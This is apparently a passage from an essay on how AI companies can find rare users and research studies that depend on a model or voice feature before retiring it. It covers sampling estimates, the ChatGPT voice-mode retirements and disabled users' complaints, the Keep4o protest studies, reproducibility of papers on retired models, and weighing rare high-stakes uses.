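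These filters are reasonable for a public report, but a company does not have to apply all of them when making its own decisions. When Anthropic uses Clio to find people who break its rules, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and it can trace results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see the results. Anthropic could run a similar search before retiring a model, to find people the retirement would hurt.

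A serious objection is that people who confide in a chatbot about an illness may not want its maker searching for them, even to help. Looking at individual accounts is also easier to justify when someone may be harming others. A company could avoid most of the intrusion by having software count the possible cases without showing any conversations to staff. It would then know roughly how many people to worry about before deciding whether to look more closely.

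### Estimating the uses nobody has seen

The rule of three applies to one use that somebody has thought of. A company may also want to know how much of its traffic consists of uses that it has not seen at all. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives a surprisingly simple answer:

share of traffic from unseen uses ≈ N₁/N

where N is the number of conversations in the sample and N₁ is the number of uses that appear exactly once.

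Suppose a sample of twenty conversations contains eight about emails, five about computer code, three about recipes, two about translating letters, one about reading a medicine label and one about making slurred speech readable. Two uses appear exactly once, so the estimate is that about 2/20, or one in ten, of further conversations will involve a use that is not on the list.

This works because the next conversation to arrive is nearly as likely to show a new use as one taken out of the sample at random is to have a use missing from the other nineteen. That use will be missing only if it appeared exactly once in the sample, which happens two times in twenty. The estimate is very rough with only twenty conversations, but it becomes more reliable as the sample grows.

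On a large service, even a small share of unseen uses can mean many conversations. If a sample of a million conversations contained 2,000 uses that appeared only once, unseen uses would make up about 0.2 percent of all conversations. On the woman's service, that would be 20,000 conversations a day. Each unseen use would probably account for fewer than 3 conversations per million, so there would have to be hundreds of them to make up 0.2 percent.

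The estimate doesn't show what the unseen uses are or whether any of them matters. It also depends on how finely the company divides uses. If "writing" counts as one use, almost no use will appear only once. OpenAI's June 2026 analysis sorts messages into 53 categories, and in a large sample every category would probably appear many times. N₁ and the estimate would then both be zero, because any new kind of use would be counted under an existing category.

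When usage data is clustered with a privacy filter, the filter removes uses that appear only once, so outsiders cannot calculate N₁, the number of such uses, from the published clusters. A company could calculate it before filtering and publish only the resulting percentage, which would expose nobody. It should count uses that appear in only one account, rather than uses that appear only once, because one person who dictates all day could otherwise make a rare use look established.

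### Searching the old model's own traffic

The most useful step is to sample from the model that the company wants to retire. Suppose that model handles 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages, or 2.5 million. A random sample of a million messages from the whole service would include only about a thousand of them. If the company instead draws all million from the old model and finds no case, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 per million of that model's messages, or seven or eight a day. Finding no case in the general sample would give a limit of 7,500 a day across the service.

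This method, called *stratified sampling*, divides the traffic into groups and draws a separate sample from each. It can also make a classifier's flags far more reliable. Suppose that everyone with the 1-in-100,000 use has stayed on the old model because nothing else works for them, and that their messages therefore make up 1 in 100 of that model's traffic. The classifier that was right in 0.9 percent of its flags across the whole service would be right in about 90 percent of its flags on the old model.

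When a model is little used, the company may be able to afford to analyse all of its traffic, rather than a sample, before withdrawing it. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices. At that rate, processing all 2.5 million messages from a day's traffic would cost about $1,220, even if every message were a separate conversation of average length.

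Occasional users need to be sampled as a separate group. In a random sample of messages, someone who sends a hundred a week is a hundred times more likely to appear than someone who sends one. Choosing accounts at random, and then one conversation from each, gives both people the same chance of appearing.

The company can also spread its sample over a full year. Classifying a million messages costs the same whether they come from one month or twelve, and the longer period includes seasonal uses such as help with tax returns, exams and winter illnesses. The company cannot sample conversations it has already deleted, and Clio's published analyses exclude customers whose agreements prevent Anthropic from keeping their data.

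Targeted searches help when somebody can guess what to look for. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and then ran Clio on those alone, so that small patterns were less likely to be missed among requests for computer code. Before a retirement, a company could do the same with conversations that mention a disability, a medicine or a court deadline. But this search could miss the woman with slurred speech, who may never have mentioned her stroke to the model while dictating.

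A conversation also cannot show whether she has tried the newer models and found that they change her meaning, so the company has to ask. Surveys have the same sampling limit as messages. If 5,000 randomly chosen users of a model answer and none reports depending on it, the true share could still be as high as 0.06 percent. Among the roughly 130,000 people who may have been choosing GPT-4o each day, that would be 78 people. The real limit is probably higher, because people who struggle to type or who open the model once a month are less likely to answer.

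## Finding the people who depend on a model or feature

A company can know exactly how often someone uses a feature without knowing what they would do if it were gone, and so whether they depend on it. Suppose a retired teacher and the woman with slurred speech both dictate to the same old model twenty times a day. The teacher would do just as well with a newer model after a few minutes of getting used to it, but the woman would lose her way of explaining a dose to her pharmacist.

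A rough formula for what each person loses is

loss = value of the old feature − value of the best substitute + cost of switching

People who rarely use a feature will miss it less often, but a feature that someone needs once a month can still be irreplaceable. Substitutes are also more useful to some people than to others. OpenAI removed voice conversations from ChatGPT's Mac app on 15 January 2026. It told users that they could still talk to ChatGPT on its website, on phones and in the Windows app, as 9to5Mac's *You'll soon lose access to ChatGPT's Voice feature on macOS* (2025) reported. Most Mac owners could open a browser, but someone who had spent weeks setting up accessibility software around the app might have had to start again. OpenAI has since brought voice back to the Mac app, according to its help page *ChatGPT Voice*.

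### The two retirements of Standard voice

ChatGPT has three voice modes, Standard, Advanced and Live, and OpenAI has twice announced that it would retire Standard, the oldest. In August 2025 it said it would remove Standard in thirty days. Advanced would be the only choice from 9 September, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT users complain about losing Standard voice mode*. Users objected on Reddit and on OpenAI's own forum, and on 9 September OpenAI reversed its decision. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard*, OpenAI wrote that it had heard Standard was "special to many" and would keep it while addressing some of the feedback in Advanced. The notice did not mention disabled users or how many people used Standard.

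Fourteen months later OpenAI tried again, announcing on 10 November 2026 that it would retire both the Standard and Advanced voice modes on 11 December. People who have selected an older mode will move to Live automatically. In *ChatGPT — 更新紀錄* (2026), the Chinese edition of its release notes, OpenAI wrote that "virtually all" people using voice in ChatGPT had moved to GPT-Live, the model behind Live mode. It also wrote that voice usage had nearly doubled since GPT-Live came out in July, and that having one mode would make voice simpler to use and easier to improve. Sunny K S noted in *ChatGPT Is Killing Two Voice Modes. Why Is It Betting on Live?* that OpenAI had not specified what it meant by usage.

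"Virtually all" could still leave out many people. More than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT in July, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). If 99.9 percent of a group that size used Live, 150,000 people would not. The real number could be higher or lower, because the 150 million included people who only used Dictation, which turns speech into a typed message, and because voice use has grown since.

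That growth would lower Standard's share even if nobody stopped using it, as with older models on OpenRouter. New users probably mostly used Live, since OpenAI made it the default at launch.

The figure does not include people who have given up on voice. Someone who tried Live, found that it kept interrupting and went back to struggling with a keyboard no longer counts as "using voice in ChatGPT".

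### How the three voice systems work

Standard, which dates from 2023, uses one model to turn the user's speech into text, a second to write an answer and a third to read the answer aloud. OpenAI says that this made responses slow and stilted and that information could get lost between the models. But some users prized Standard's text-based answers. In the forum thread *Standard Voice Is the Gold Standard*, one of them described it as a hands-free version of "read aloud", with the full-length answers that ChatGPT gives in writing.

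Advanced followed in 2024 and uses a single model that both takes in and produces sound. It responds faster and can pick up cues such as how quickly someone is talking. It still has to wait for its turn, and it treats silence as the sign that the user has finished. OpenAI acknowledges that Advanced could mistake even a brief pause for the end of a turn and interrupt.

That is a nuisance for most people, but a much bigger problem for someone whose illness causes long pauses in the middle of sentences. Suppose such a person asks, "Can I take ibuprofen", pauses for two seconds, and then says, "with warfarin?" A system that waits one second will answer only the first half. That answer may well be yes, but taking the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding.

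GPT-Live is *full-duplex*, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. Many times a second, it chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool such as web search, so silence no longer has to end the user's turn. It also passes harder questions to a stronger model while it keeps the conversation going, which may help with the complaint that Advanced gave shallow answers.

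### Disabled users' complaints, and which still hold

The most specific complaint comes from a petition called *Ensure Accessibility in OpenAI's Voice Interface*. Its author, who is disabled, used Standard voice to communicate when too weak to type. Advanced voice cut the author off when their speech was slow or broken, and it did not show on screen what they had said. The petition, dated 16 September 2025, has 98 signatures. OpenAI had agreed to keep Standard a week earlier, so the author may not have heard or may not have found the setting. To get Standard back, users had to open Settings, then "Customize ChatGPT", then the "Advanced" section, and turn Advanced voice off.

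A commenter on TechIssuesToday argued on 5 September 2025 that losing hands-free mode would force blind and visually impaired people to press buttons. On OpenAI's forum, a person with Parkinson's wrote in the thread *Improving Accessibility for Disabled Users in ChatGPT* that they needed a clear, expressive voice because a robotic one was harder to follow. Their complaint was about particular voices rather than Standard itself. The forum closed the thread to replies after 18 hours.

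Each of these accounts comes from one person, and they don't show how many others have the same problem. But they are specific enough to compare with what OpenAI says about GPT-Live.

The interruptions have probably become less frequent but not stopped. In July OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT Voice now waits when someone pauses to think, and users can ask it at the start to stay quiet until they want a response. OpenAI also warns on its help page that long pauses may still cause Live to respond. In OpenAI's tests, which covered interruptions, people strongly preferred GPT-Live to Advanced after five to ten minutes of conversation. The announcement has no separate results for people with slow or impaired speech, and no such comparison with Standard, the mode the petition's author wanted to keep.

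The complaint about the missing text still seems to hold. In Live, ChatGPT's answers appear on screen as it speaks them. For the user's words, OpenAI mentions only a transcript, which it adds to the chat after the conversation and which may not match what the person said. That is too late for someone with unclear speech, who needs to see a misheard word before ChatGPT acts on it.

On 18 November 2026, eight days after the retirement notice, OpenAI introduced a partial substitute called Live Dictation. It shows people's words as they talk, and they can then correct the text and send it as an ordinary message. This might suit someone who can manage a few taps but not a keyboard, though it does not offer the spoken conversation of a voice mode.

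ChatGPT's phone app only partly supports hands-free use. It can start a voice conversation as soon as it opens, and the conversation can continue while the phone is locked. But when ChatGPT needs permission to act in a connected app, the user has to approve it on the screen, because OpenAI does not support spoken approval. Plus subscribers can use Live for only three hours in any 24. When a conversation ends, OpenAI suggests continuing in text or starting Voice again, but a person who has used up the three hours and is too weak to type can do neither.

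Some people who did not mention a disability relied on Standard for work. In *Standard Voice retirement will break workflows for Pro users*, subscribers complained that custom GPTs could not carry out actions in other services in Advanced. In another thread, *Concern*, a user had connected custom GPTs to note-taking and accounting software and talked to them while driving. Live can use connected apps, which may solve the problem for some of these users, but OpenAI's help page does not specify whether custom GPT actions work in Live.

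### Blind users and Advanced voice

Disabled people do not all depend on the same mode, and some have more to lose from the retirement of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. In June 2025 Adams and Di Blasi (2025) ran a workshop for blind and low-vision people, *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode Demonstration*, on how they were using it. *From Screen Readers to Conversation Partners*, in the Top Tech Tidbits newsletter for the same audience, described talking to AI as a new kind of interface and explicitly not as a story about a gadget. These sources are good evidence that blind people take voice AI seriously, but establishing how many people would be stuck without a particular mode would take a survey by OpenAI or a disability organisation.

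Advanced voice lets a user point a phone's camera at something and talk to ChatGPT about it, which could be very valuable to blind people. Live does not support video or screen sharing, so OpenAI will keep Advanced running for those two purposes until it does. McNeal (2026) noted in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* that the company had given no timeframe.

This exception is sensible and probably easy to identify, since anybody comparing the features of Advanced and Live would notice that only one has video. A company is much more likely to overlook a benefit like "gives me time to finish my sentence", because it is not on a list of features.

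Even a feature that stays available may be hard for a blind person to use. In *Serious accessibility regressions in ChatGPT with VoiceOver and NVDA*, a thread on the AppleVis forum, a ChatGPT Plus subscriber reported that the camera control in the iPhone app did not work reliably with VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader. The subscriber also reported being unable to turn on several features on a computer that sighted users select with a mouse. Someone who cannot reach the camera button may look the same in OpenAI's usage data as someone who doesn't want to use the camera.

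### Two studies of the Keep4o protest

Researchers have studied the protest over GPT-4o more closely than the one over Standard voice. Two studies collected posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, which users adopted when OpenAI first withdrew the model in August 2025.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 13 percent of the posts showed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, in which people had built GPT-4o into their work or other tasks. About 27 percent showed relational attachment, in which people treated it as a companion. Each figure includes the 6 percent that showed both. Well over half of the posts contained none of the ten themes. One writer had relied on the model as a partner in a creative business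 and called losing it without notice a huge blow. Another credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression.

The two groups are less clearly divided than the percentages suggest. Lai lists "parasocial bonding", a one-sided emotional tie, under instrumental dependency in the codebook, but gives it as an example of relational attachment in the results. The 13 percent also can't be read as a share of people, because the posts came from only 381 accounts and the ten most active wrote 28 percent of them.

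Wu used a far larger collection of 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a small relative of the model in dispute, sorted them according to Wu's written rules. Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, about 40 percent gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Wu allowed up to two reasons per post:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
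|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% |

The category closest to dependence, "no equivalent alternative", appeared in 6,448 posts, or about 11 percent of those Wu could classify. The sorting seems reasonably reliable because a human researcher agreed well with the majority of five models on a sample of 200 posts. Their agreement scored 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Wu describes these checks as preliminary.

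But a post claiming that nothing else works is evidence of what its writer believes, and it may not show whether the writer has tried the newer models or on which tasks they failed. We also can't tell from either study how many people needed GPT-4o because of a disability. None of Lai's ten themes covers disability, and Wu groups accessibility with equality and the relationship between humans and AI under "public value and social ethics".

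### The limits of protest as evidence

Only a small minority of users protest. Even if all 6,270 accounts in Wu's study belonged to people still using GPT-4o in January 2026, they would have been at most about 5 percent of the 129,000 or more who chose it on an average day. The others may have been content to switch or may not have known about the protest.

People who speak up are often well organised. As the September 2025 deadline for Standard approached, one forum user posted a Guardian journalist's contact details and urged others to get in touch. *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), a November petition, was written mainly by a business owner who founded a forum with more than 1,100 members. The disabled author's 2025 petition, which had 98 signatures, had no comparable organisation behind it.

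The 2026 petition also advises supporters to write about their work, the product's functions and accessibility. It tells them to avoid centring their messages on ChatGPT as a romantic partner or only companion, on being unable to cope without a particular voice, or on personal crises. This is shrewd, since OpenAI has said publicly that it worries about emotional reliance, but it means OpenAI cannot assume that the messages it receives give people's actual reasons. Messages that follow the advice will overstate accessibility needs relative to emotional ones, and the people in the worst distress may not mention it.

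Some of the anger is about how a company behaves. Lai found that 52 percent of posts with strongly coercive language, such as "forced", also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15 percent of posts with little or no language about losing a choice. The first group had only 31 posts, so the 52 percent figure is imprecise. Still, how loudly people protest could depend more on how a company removes a feature than on how much they need it.

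People who cannot complain are the hardest to account for. Writing a persuasive post takes energy and usually typing, and the petition's author needed Standard when too weak to type. Others will not learn about a retirement until the feature is gone. A carer may be the only person who notices that someone is communicating less well, and may not know that a software change caused it.

Strong feelings are also a poor guide to need. One user whom TechRadar quoted in 2025 was "devastated" about losing Standard's version of a voice called Cove, which had been a comfort for over a year. The distress may be entirely real, but OpenAI can't tell from it whether the person could get the same comfort from Live, which also has a Cove voice, or from something else. Another user might calmly report that the new mode cuts them off, and be unable to use ChatGPT at all.

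In November 2026 TechRadar's *I'm beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me* described the people protesting about the voice modes as a small but vocal part of ChatGPT's users. That is probably accurate, but the size of the group has little bearing on whether they are right. Complaints are most useful for identifying what to test. One credible report that Live interrupts slow speakers is enough reason to test it with slow speakers, whether the report has 98 signatures or none.

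### Ways to find dependents before a shutdown

OpenAI could begin with its own records. Live has been the default since July, so anyone still on Standard has probably chosen it. People who used Live several times and then went back are especially likely to have a reason. OpenAI could also look for accounts that used voice every week before July and have since stopped.

The records cannot identify people who speak slowly, however. OpenAI deletes the audio from Standard conversations once it has transcribed them, unless the user has agreed to share it for training. The transcript of a halting sentence may look the same as anyone else's. Wu argues more generally that companies know how their models run while users know what the models do for them, and that companies should collect that knowledge before making major changes. There are several ways of doing so:

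| Method | Whom it finds best | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions inside the product | Regular users with a problem they can describe briefly | Occasional users, and people who cannot easily answer on screen |
| Interviews with heavy users | People who have built work or routines around the feature | People who need it rarely |
| Panels of disabled people | People whose needs the company knows to recruit for | People with needs that nobody thought of |
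| Short trial outages | People who would never answer a question | Anyone who doesn't need the feature that day |

A question inside the product is easy to add, but the wording matters. If OpenAI asked Standard users whether they wanted to keep Standard, nearly all of them would presumably say yes. It would learn more by asking whether they had tried Live, what went wrong and what they would use if Standard disappeared. It could compare the answers with its records, since people who know a feature may be removed have an incentive to exaggerate. It should also let people answer by voice and without disclosing a diagnosis. The question has to stay up for months, because occasional users would probably miss one that appeared for only a week.

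Interviews take longer but reveal more, because the interviewer can watch someone do the same task with the old feature and the new one. The interviewer may discover that a person who says "I just prefer it" cannot finish the task with the replacement. Some people who feared the change will also find that the new version works. Heavy users are easy to find and usually have plenty to say, but they are also the most likely to have complained already, so a company that interviews only them risks missing people it hasn't heard from.

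A small panel of disabled people can reveal problems that a larger random sample would probably miss. Suppose that one voice user in a thousand has long pauses in their speech, and that Live cuts off half of these people. If OpenAI tested Live with twenty randomly chosen users, it would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing the problem. If it recruited five people who speak with long pauses, the chance would be about 97 percent, although five people are too few to show how common the problem is. Disability organisations could help OpenAI recruit the panel, which should include people with different needs, such as blind people who use screen readers and people who cannot use their hands. OpenAI should pay them for their time.

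In a trial outage, which engineers sometimes call a brownout, a company switches a feature off for a few hours or a day to see what happens. This can reach people who ignore surveys and have never complained, but it also hurts the people it is meant to find. Someone who relies on Standard to speak to a carer could lose that ability for the day, so a complete outage would be reckless here. It would be safer for OpenAI to announce the trial, move a small random group of Standard users to Live, and let them return at once with a spoken command or a single tap. OpenAI could then ask those who went back what they had been trying to do.

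Even a well-run trial would miss most occasional users, just as a daily usage count does. Repeating it on ten separate days would give the company about a 29 percent chance of finding someone who needs the feature on one unpredictable day a month. It would also disrupt daily users on each of those ten days.

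## Finding the research that depends on a model

A published experiment can depend on a model that nobody is currently using. For example, a research group might test one snapshot on 1,500 questions about drug interactions, and a hospital might want to check the result three years later. This check, called a *replication*, may take only a few thousand requests, but they must go to the same snapshot because another model could answer differently. Until the hospital runs the check, the study generates no traffic, so the provider could not learn from usage logs or a trial outage that anyone needs the model.

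Research barely shows up in usage data even while it is under way. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, describe a hypothetical study that uses GPT-4o to classify people's positions in online political discussions. The study makes 45,000 requests and costs $11.25. On a service that handles ten million conversations a day, those requests would make up about 12 in every million conversations over a year, even if each request counted as a conversation.

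The number of published results that depend on a model keeps growing even as use of the model falls. If researchers use a model in 100 papers in its first year, 300 in its second, 50 in its third and 10 in its fourth, yearly use has fallen 97 percent from its peak, but 460 papers depend on the model. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) found this rise and fall in most of 62 models, using 108,514 papers that cited them. Models released in 2019 reached their peak after about four years, and those released in 2023 after about eighteen months. A company that looks only at recent traffic will therefore tend to retire a model when more papers than ever depend on it.

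OpenAI cited "declining usage" when it deprecated several older models in September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. They included gpt-4-0314, the first GPT-4 snapshot, which OpenAI shut down on 26 March 2026. OpenAI emails customers who are "actively using" a model it plans to retire. A research group that finished its experiments the year before would presumably get no email.

### The withdrawal of code-davinci-002

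Codex was a group of OpenAI models trained to write code, which the company had offered as a free beta since 2021. On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Codex that Thursday. The best-known model affected was code-davinci-002. Willison (2023) noted in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API* that people were using Codex for "all sorts of other purposes" besides code.

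Nobody had a list of the affected research. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reported finding 96 computer science preprints from after August 2021 with "Codex" in their abstracts. The count excludes papers published elsewhere or still in progress, and it may include some that only mentioned Codex. The article also warned that "hundreds" of papers would no longer be reproducible, which is possible but more than its count supports.

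An OpenAI spokesperson replied that Codex had always been a free beta with tight limits on use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). After widespread criticism, Altman wrote, "We didn’t realize how much people liked this model", and promised to keep supporting Codex for researchers. They had to apply through a form, and AI Snake Oil objected that OpenAI had not explained who counted as a researcher or how long the access would last.

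The model outlived its announced shutdown. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a fifteen-minute failure on 2 June, ten weeks after the model was due to shut down. Microsoft also sold access to it through its Azure cloud service. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, nobody could set up the model after 6 July 2023, but customers who had set it up before then could keep it until 14 June 2024. When Microsoft published the notice, its recommended replacement, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, was not yet available. OpenAI later scheduled that replacement for shutdown on 28 September 2026.

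### How many papers rest on retired models

Dong and colleagues have made the largest count so far. They took 74,029 papers published between 2018 and June 2026 from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. They used a language model to list every model run in each paper, excluding those only cited. In a hand check of 100 papers, 94.6 percent of the listed models were correct. The researchers then looked up the retirement dates of closed models (those whose weights are not released) from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

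They found 20,575 papers that used at least one of these closed models, and OpenAI's models appeared in 95 percent of them.

| Status of the closed models on 24 June 2026 | Papers | Share of the 20,575 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one deprecated | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| At least one shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| All shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

The figure in the second row has probably grown a lot since June, because OpenAI had scheduled several more GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots for shutdown on 23 October, and GPT-4 alone appears in more than 6,500 of the papers.

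Only 14 percent of the closed-model mentions gave an exact snapshot. Nearly a third were too vague to match with any retirement date, often because they gave only a product name such as "ChatGPT". Dong and colleagues therefore describe their figures as lower bounds. The figures probably are lower bounds, but this isn't certain because the researchers also assigned retirement dates to general model names. An author who wrote "GPT-4" may have used the snapshot that OpenAI shut down in March or one that still worked in June.

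In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of biomedical papers and found 8,931 uses of identifiable models in 5,242 papers. For about 42 percent of these uses, the model's retirement date fell before publication or less than two years after it. In 256 cases, the model had already been retired when the paper came out.

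Probably no one will rerun most of these studies, so the counts show how many could need a retired model rather than how many do. They are still far more informative than the model's traffic.

### Searching the literature before a retirement

A company could use the same method to find papers that used the model it plans to retire, then ask their authors whether anyone still needs it. Dong and colleagues needed about 90 hours on a single high-end chip, including failed attempts, to process all their papers. That is very little computing for a company that runs large models.

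A search of published papers would miss work still in peer review. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears in 172 of the papers that Wolfrath and colleagues collected, and 57 of those, a third, came out after Anthropic retired it. Preprints might have revealed some of the 57 before the shutdown.

The company's records could help fill both gaps. The company knows which accounts requested a particular snapshot, even when the resulting paper just calls the model "GPT-4". It could email every university account that had made substantial use of the snapshot, including those that had been inactive for a year.

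### Retirement and the other reasons that studies fail

Keeping every model available would not make most of this research reproducible. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 studies from two leading 2024 software engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of those appeared to come with complete code and data, and the researchers could get only five to run. They reproduced two of the five in part and none in full.

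Dong and colleagues cite this work as showing that none of 85 studies could be fully reproduced, which overstates it. The other 80 never reached the stage of a completed rerun, mostly for reasons unrelated to retirement. Thirty-five of the 85 studies had no public code or data, and another 15 had materials too incomplete to recover. Among the 18 more promising studies, Angermeir and colleagues ran into these problems, often several at once:

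| Problem | Studies affected, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Missing files | 6 |
| Missing or conflicting versions of supporting software | 6 |
| Errors in the code | 5 |
| Retired models | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Materials that would not run | 2 |
| Code that could not cope with errors | 2 |
| A discontinued outside service | 1 |

Four of the five studies that used a now-retired model had at least one of the other problems. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of 640 papers, also found persistent problems with code, software versions and access.

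Retirement is the one problem that researchers cannot repair. Angermeir and colleagues rebuilt missing evaluation code for one study and tracked down old software for another. They chose not to contact the original authors, who might have supplied more of what was missing. But one of the five studies had run most of its experiments on code-davinci-002, and they could not rerun those because the model had been retired.

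### Do findings survive a change of model?

Arguably, a finding worth having should hold on more than one model. If a prompt-writing technique works only on a model from 2023, few people will care about it in 2026, so little is lost when the model is retired. Researchers can test the technique on current models instead.

The five reruns give this reply mixed support. One study had measured how well models write regular expressions (patterns for searching text), using the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Angermeir and colleagues reran it on the January 2024 snapshot. Only 5 of the 26 results they checked were consistent with the originals, but the trends were the same. For example, the model still did better with ten attempts at a pattern than with one.

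The study that had relied on code-davinci-002 held up less well. Its method added extra information about a piece of code to the prompt to improve the model's summary. On the GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot available for the rerun, the method still helped slightly with Java but made summaries of Python and PHP worse.

The largest gap was in a study of translation between programming languages, which reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9 percent of Python programs successfully. The reruns averaged roughly 50 percent. The original paper did not specify which snapshot of GPT-4 it used, and Angermeir and colleagues had to reconstruct the software that ran the translated programs. The drop could come from the model, from that software or from a mistake in the original study. AI Snake Oil had described this problem in 2023. A failed replication on a newer model cannot show whether the first result was wrong,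 so the old model remains useful for checking published results, even to people who would not otherwise use it.

Some research claims don't depend on continued access to the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. Anyone can check a mathematical proof after the model that produced it is gone, and a well-documented success still shows that some system could do the task. But a claim about how accurately a particular model diagnoses an illness, or whether it does so better than a rival, needs a fixed version that others can test.

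The same snapshot can also give different results from one run to the next. Angermeir and colleagues ran one test for security flaws in code thirty times on a single snapshot, and the share of warnings that were correct ranged from 50 to 82 percent. A study that reports a single, unusually good run may fail to replicate even if the company keeps the model available.

### What researchers and companies can do

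Recording the exact model snapshot takes an author almost no effort. Wolfrath and colleagues compare it to reporting a drug's lot number in a clinical study. Doing so would make literature searches far more useful to a company planning to retire a model, but it cannot restore access to a model already retired.

Dong and colleagues propose a checklist that goes further. For each model that a company hosts, authors would report the version, the dates they used it, the service they reached it through, the approximate cost, whether the maker had announced a retirement date, and what others could do after the shutdown. Authors could publish the model's raw answers, name an open-weight substitute (a model whose weights anyone can download) with its own results on the task, or state that exact replication would be impossible. Dong and colleagues compared their checklist with four existing ones,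 none of which covers retirement dates or plans for afterwards.

Publishing the raw answers probably gives the most benefit for the effort of any of these. In the hypothetical $11.25 study, 45,000 answers of about ten tokens each would take up about two megabytes. Other researchers could use them to recheck the scoring and statistics years later, though they could not ask new questions or reword old ones.

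Researchers disagree about how strictly to enforce such reporting. Dong and colleagues want reviewers to treat the items they propose as reporting requirements, not as grounds for rejection, partly to protect authors with little money. Michaelov and colleagues would let reviewers reject a paper that draws conclusions from closed models without addressing problems such as unstable versions.

Open-weight models solve more of the problem, because a research group can keep its own copy. Michaelov and colleagues recommend them wherever possible, but acknowledge that running them takes computing power and expertise, and that differences in hardware and software can still change the results. Open-weight models also don't help someone studying how people use ChatGPT itself. They may be poor substitutes for a retired closed model, since the median open-weight model in the papers that Dong and colleagues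 examined had only 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

The remaining option is for companies to let researchers use retired models again. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but they have to ask its sales team, and someone with an $11 experiment is unlikely to get access that way. Replications are unusually easy to accommodate because they can wait. The woman with slurred speech needs her model every day, but researchers could run their checks during one week a year if the company had preserved the model's weights and loaded them for that week.

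## Weighing how rare a use is against what is at stake

A company that has found the people and studies depending on a model still has to decide whether their loss outweighs its reasons for retiring it. Usage share is little help, because it counts a request for a limerick and a question about a drug dose as one use each. A better comparison includes what happens when a use fails:

expected loss = number of uses × chance that no substitute works × harm per failed use

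A company can estimate the number of uses by sampling conversations. It can estimate the chance that no substitute works by asking the people who depend on those uses and by testing the replacement. The average harm from a failure is a matter of judgement.

Suppose a company can keep only one of two old features. One polishes emails, and the other reads medicine labels aloud to blind people. Let one unit of harm be ten minutes of a person's time.

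| Feature | Uses a month | No substitute | Harm per failed use | Expected loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing emails | 5 million | 1% | 1 | 50,000 |
| Reading medicine labels | 500 | 40% | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Reading medicine labels, with a lower harm estimate | 500 | 40% | 100 | 20,000 |

If a failed label reading causes 1,000 units of harm, the company should keep the label reader, even though people use the email feature ten thousand times as often. If it causes 100 units, the company should keep the email feature. The choice depends on the harm estimate, which no usage log contains.

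The two features tie when a failed label reading does an average of 250 units of harm, or about 42 hours, so the company doesn't need an exact figure. It only has to judge whether a failed reading is worse, on average, than taking a working week from somebody. Most failures will be harmless, because the person asks a neighbour or waits for the pharmacy to open. But losing forty years of life is about 2.1 million units, so the average reaches 250 if one failure in 8,400 kills somebody with forty years left.

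The average can be far from the most likely value. If the company thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the harm is 100 and a 20 percent chance that it is 10,000, the average is 2,080. A company that used only the most likely value, 100, would keep the wrong feature.

The loss also recurs every month until something replaces the old feature. If a newer model will read labels properly in two months, delaying retirement until then avoids the whole loss.

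Adding harms together like this is open to dispute. In the example, 50,000 failed email uses each cause a ten-minute delay, while the 200 failed label readings might affect a dozen people. Someone who thinks no number of ten-minute delays can outweigh a poisoning would keep the label reader under either estimate.

### Protections that rarely trigger

Usage is an especially poor guide to safety behaviours. A smoke alarm may never sound for a real fire in the thirty years that a family lives with it, and the family would still be foolish to take it down. Its value depends on how likely a fire is and how much difference the alarm would make:

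value = dangerous events × chance of triggering × chance of changing the outcome × harm avoided

A count of correct triggers covers only the first two terms. Suppose that in ten million conversations a chatbot tells 40 people who have taken too much paracetamol to go to hospital at once, even though they feel well. If one in ten of them would otherwise have stayed at home until their liver failed, the behaviour has got four people to hospital in time, though it occurred in only 0.0004 percent of conversations.

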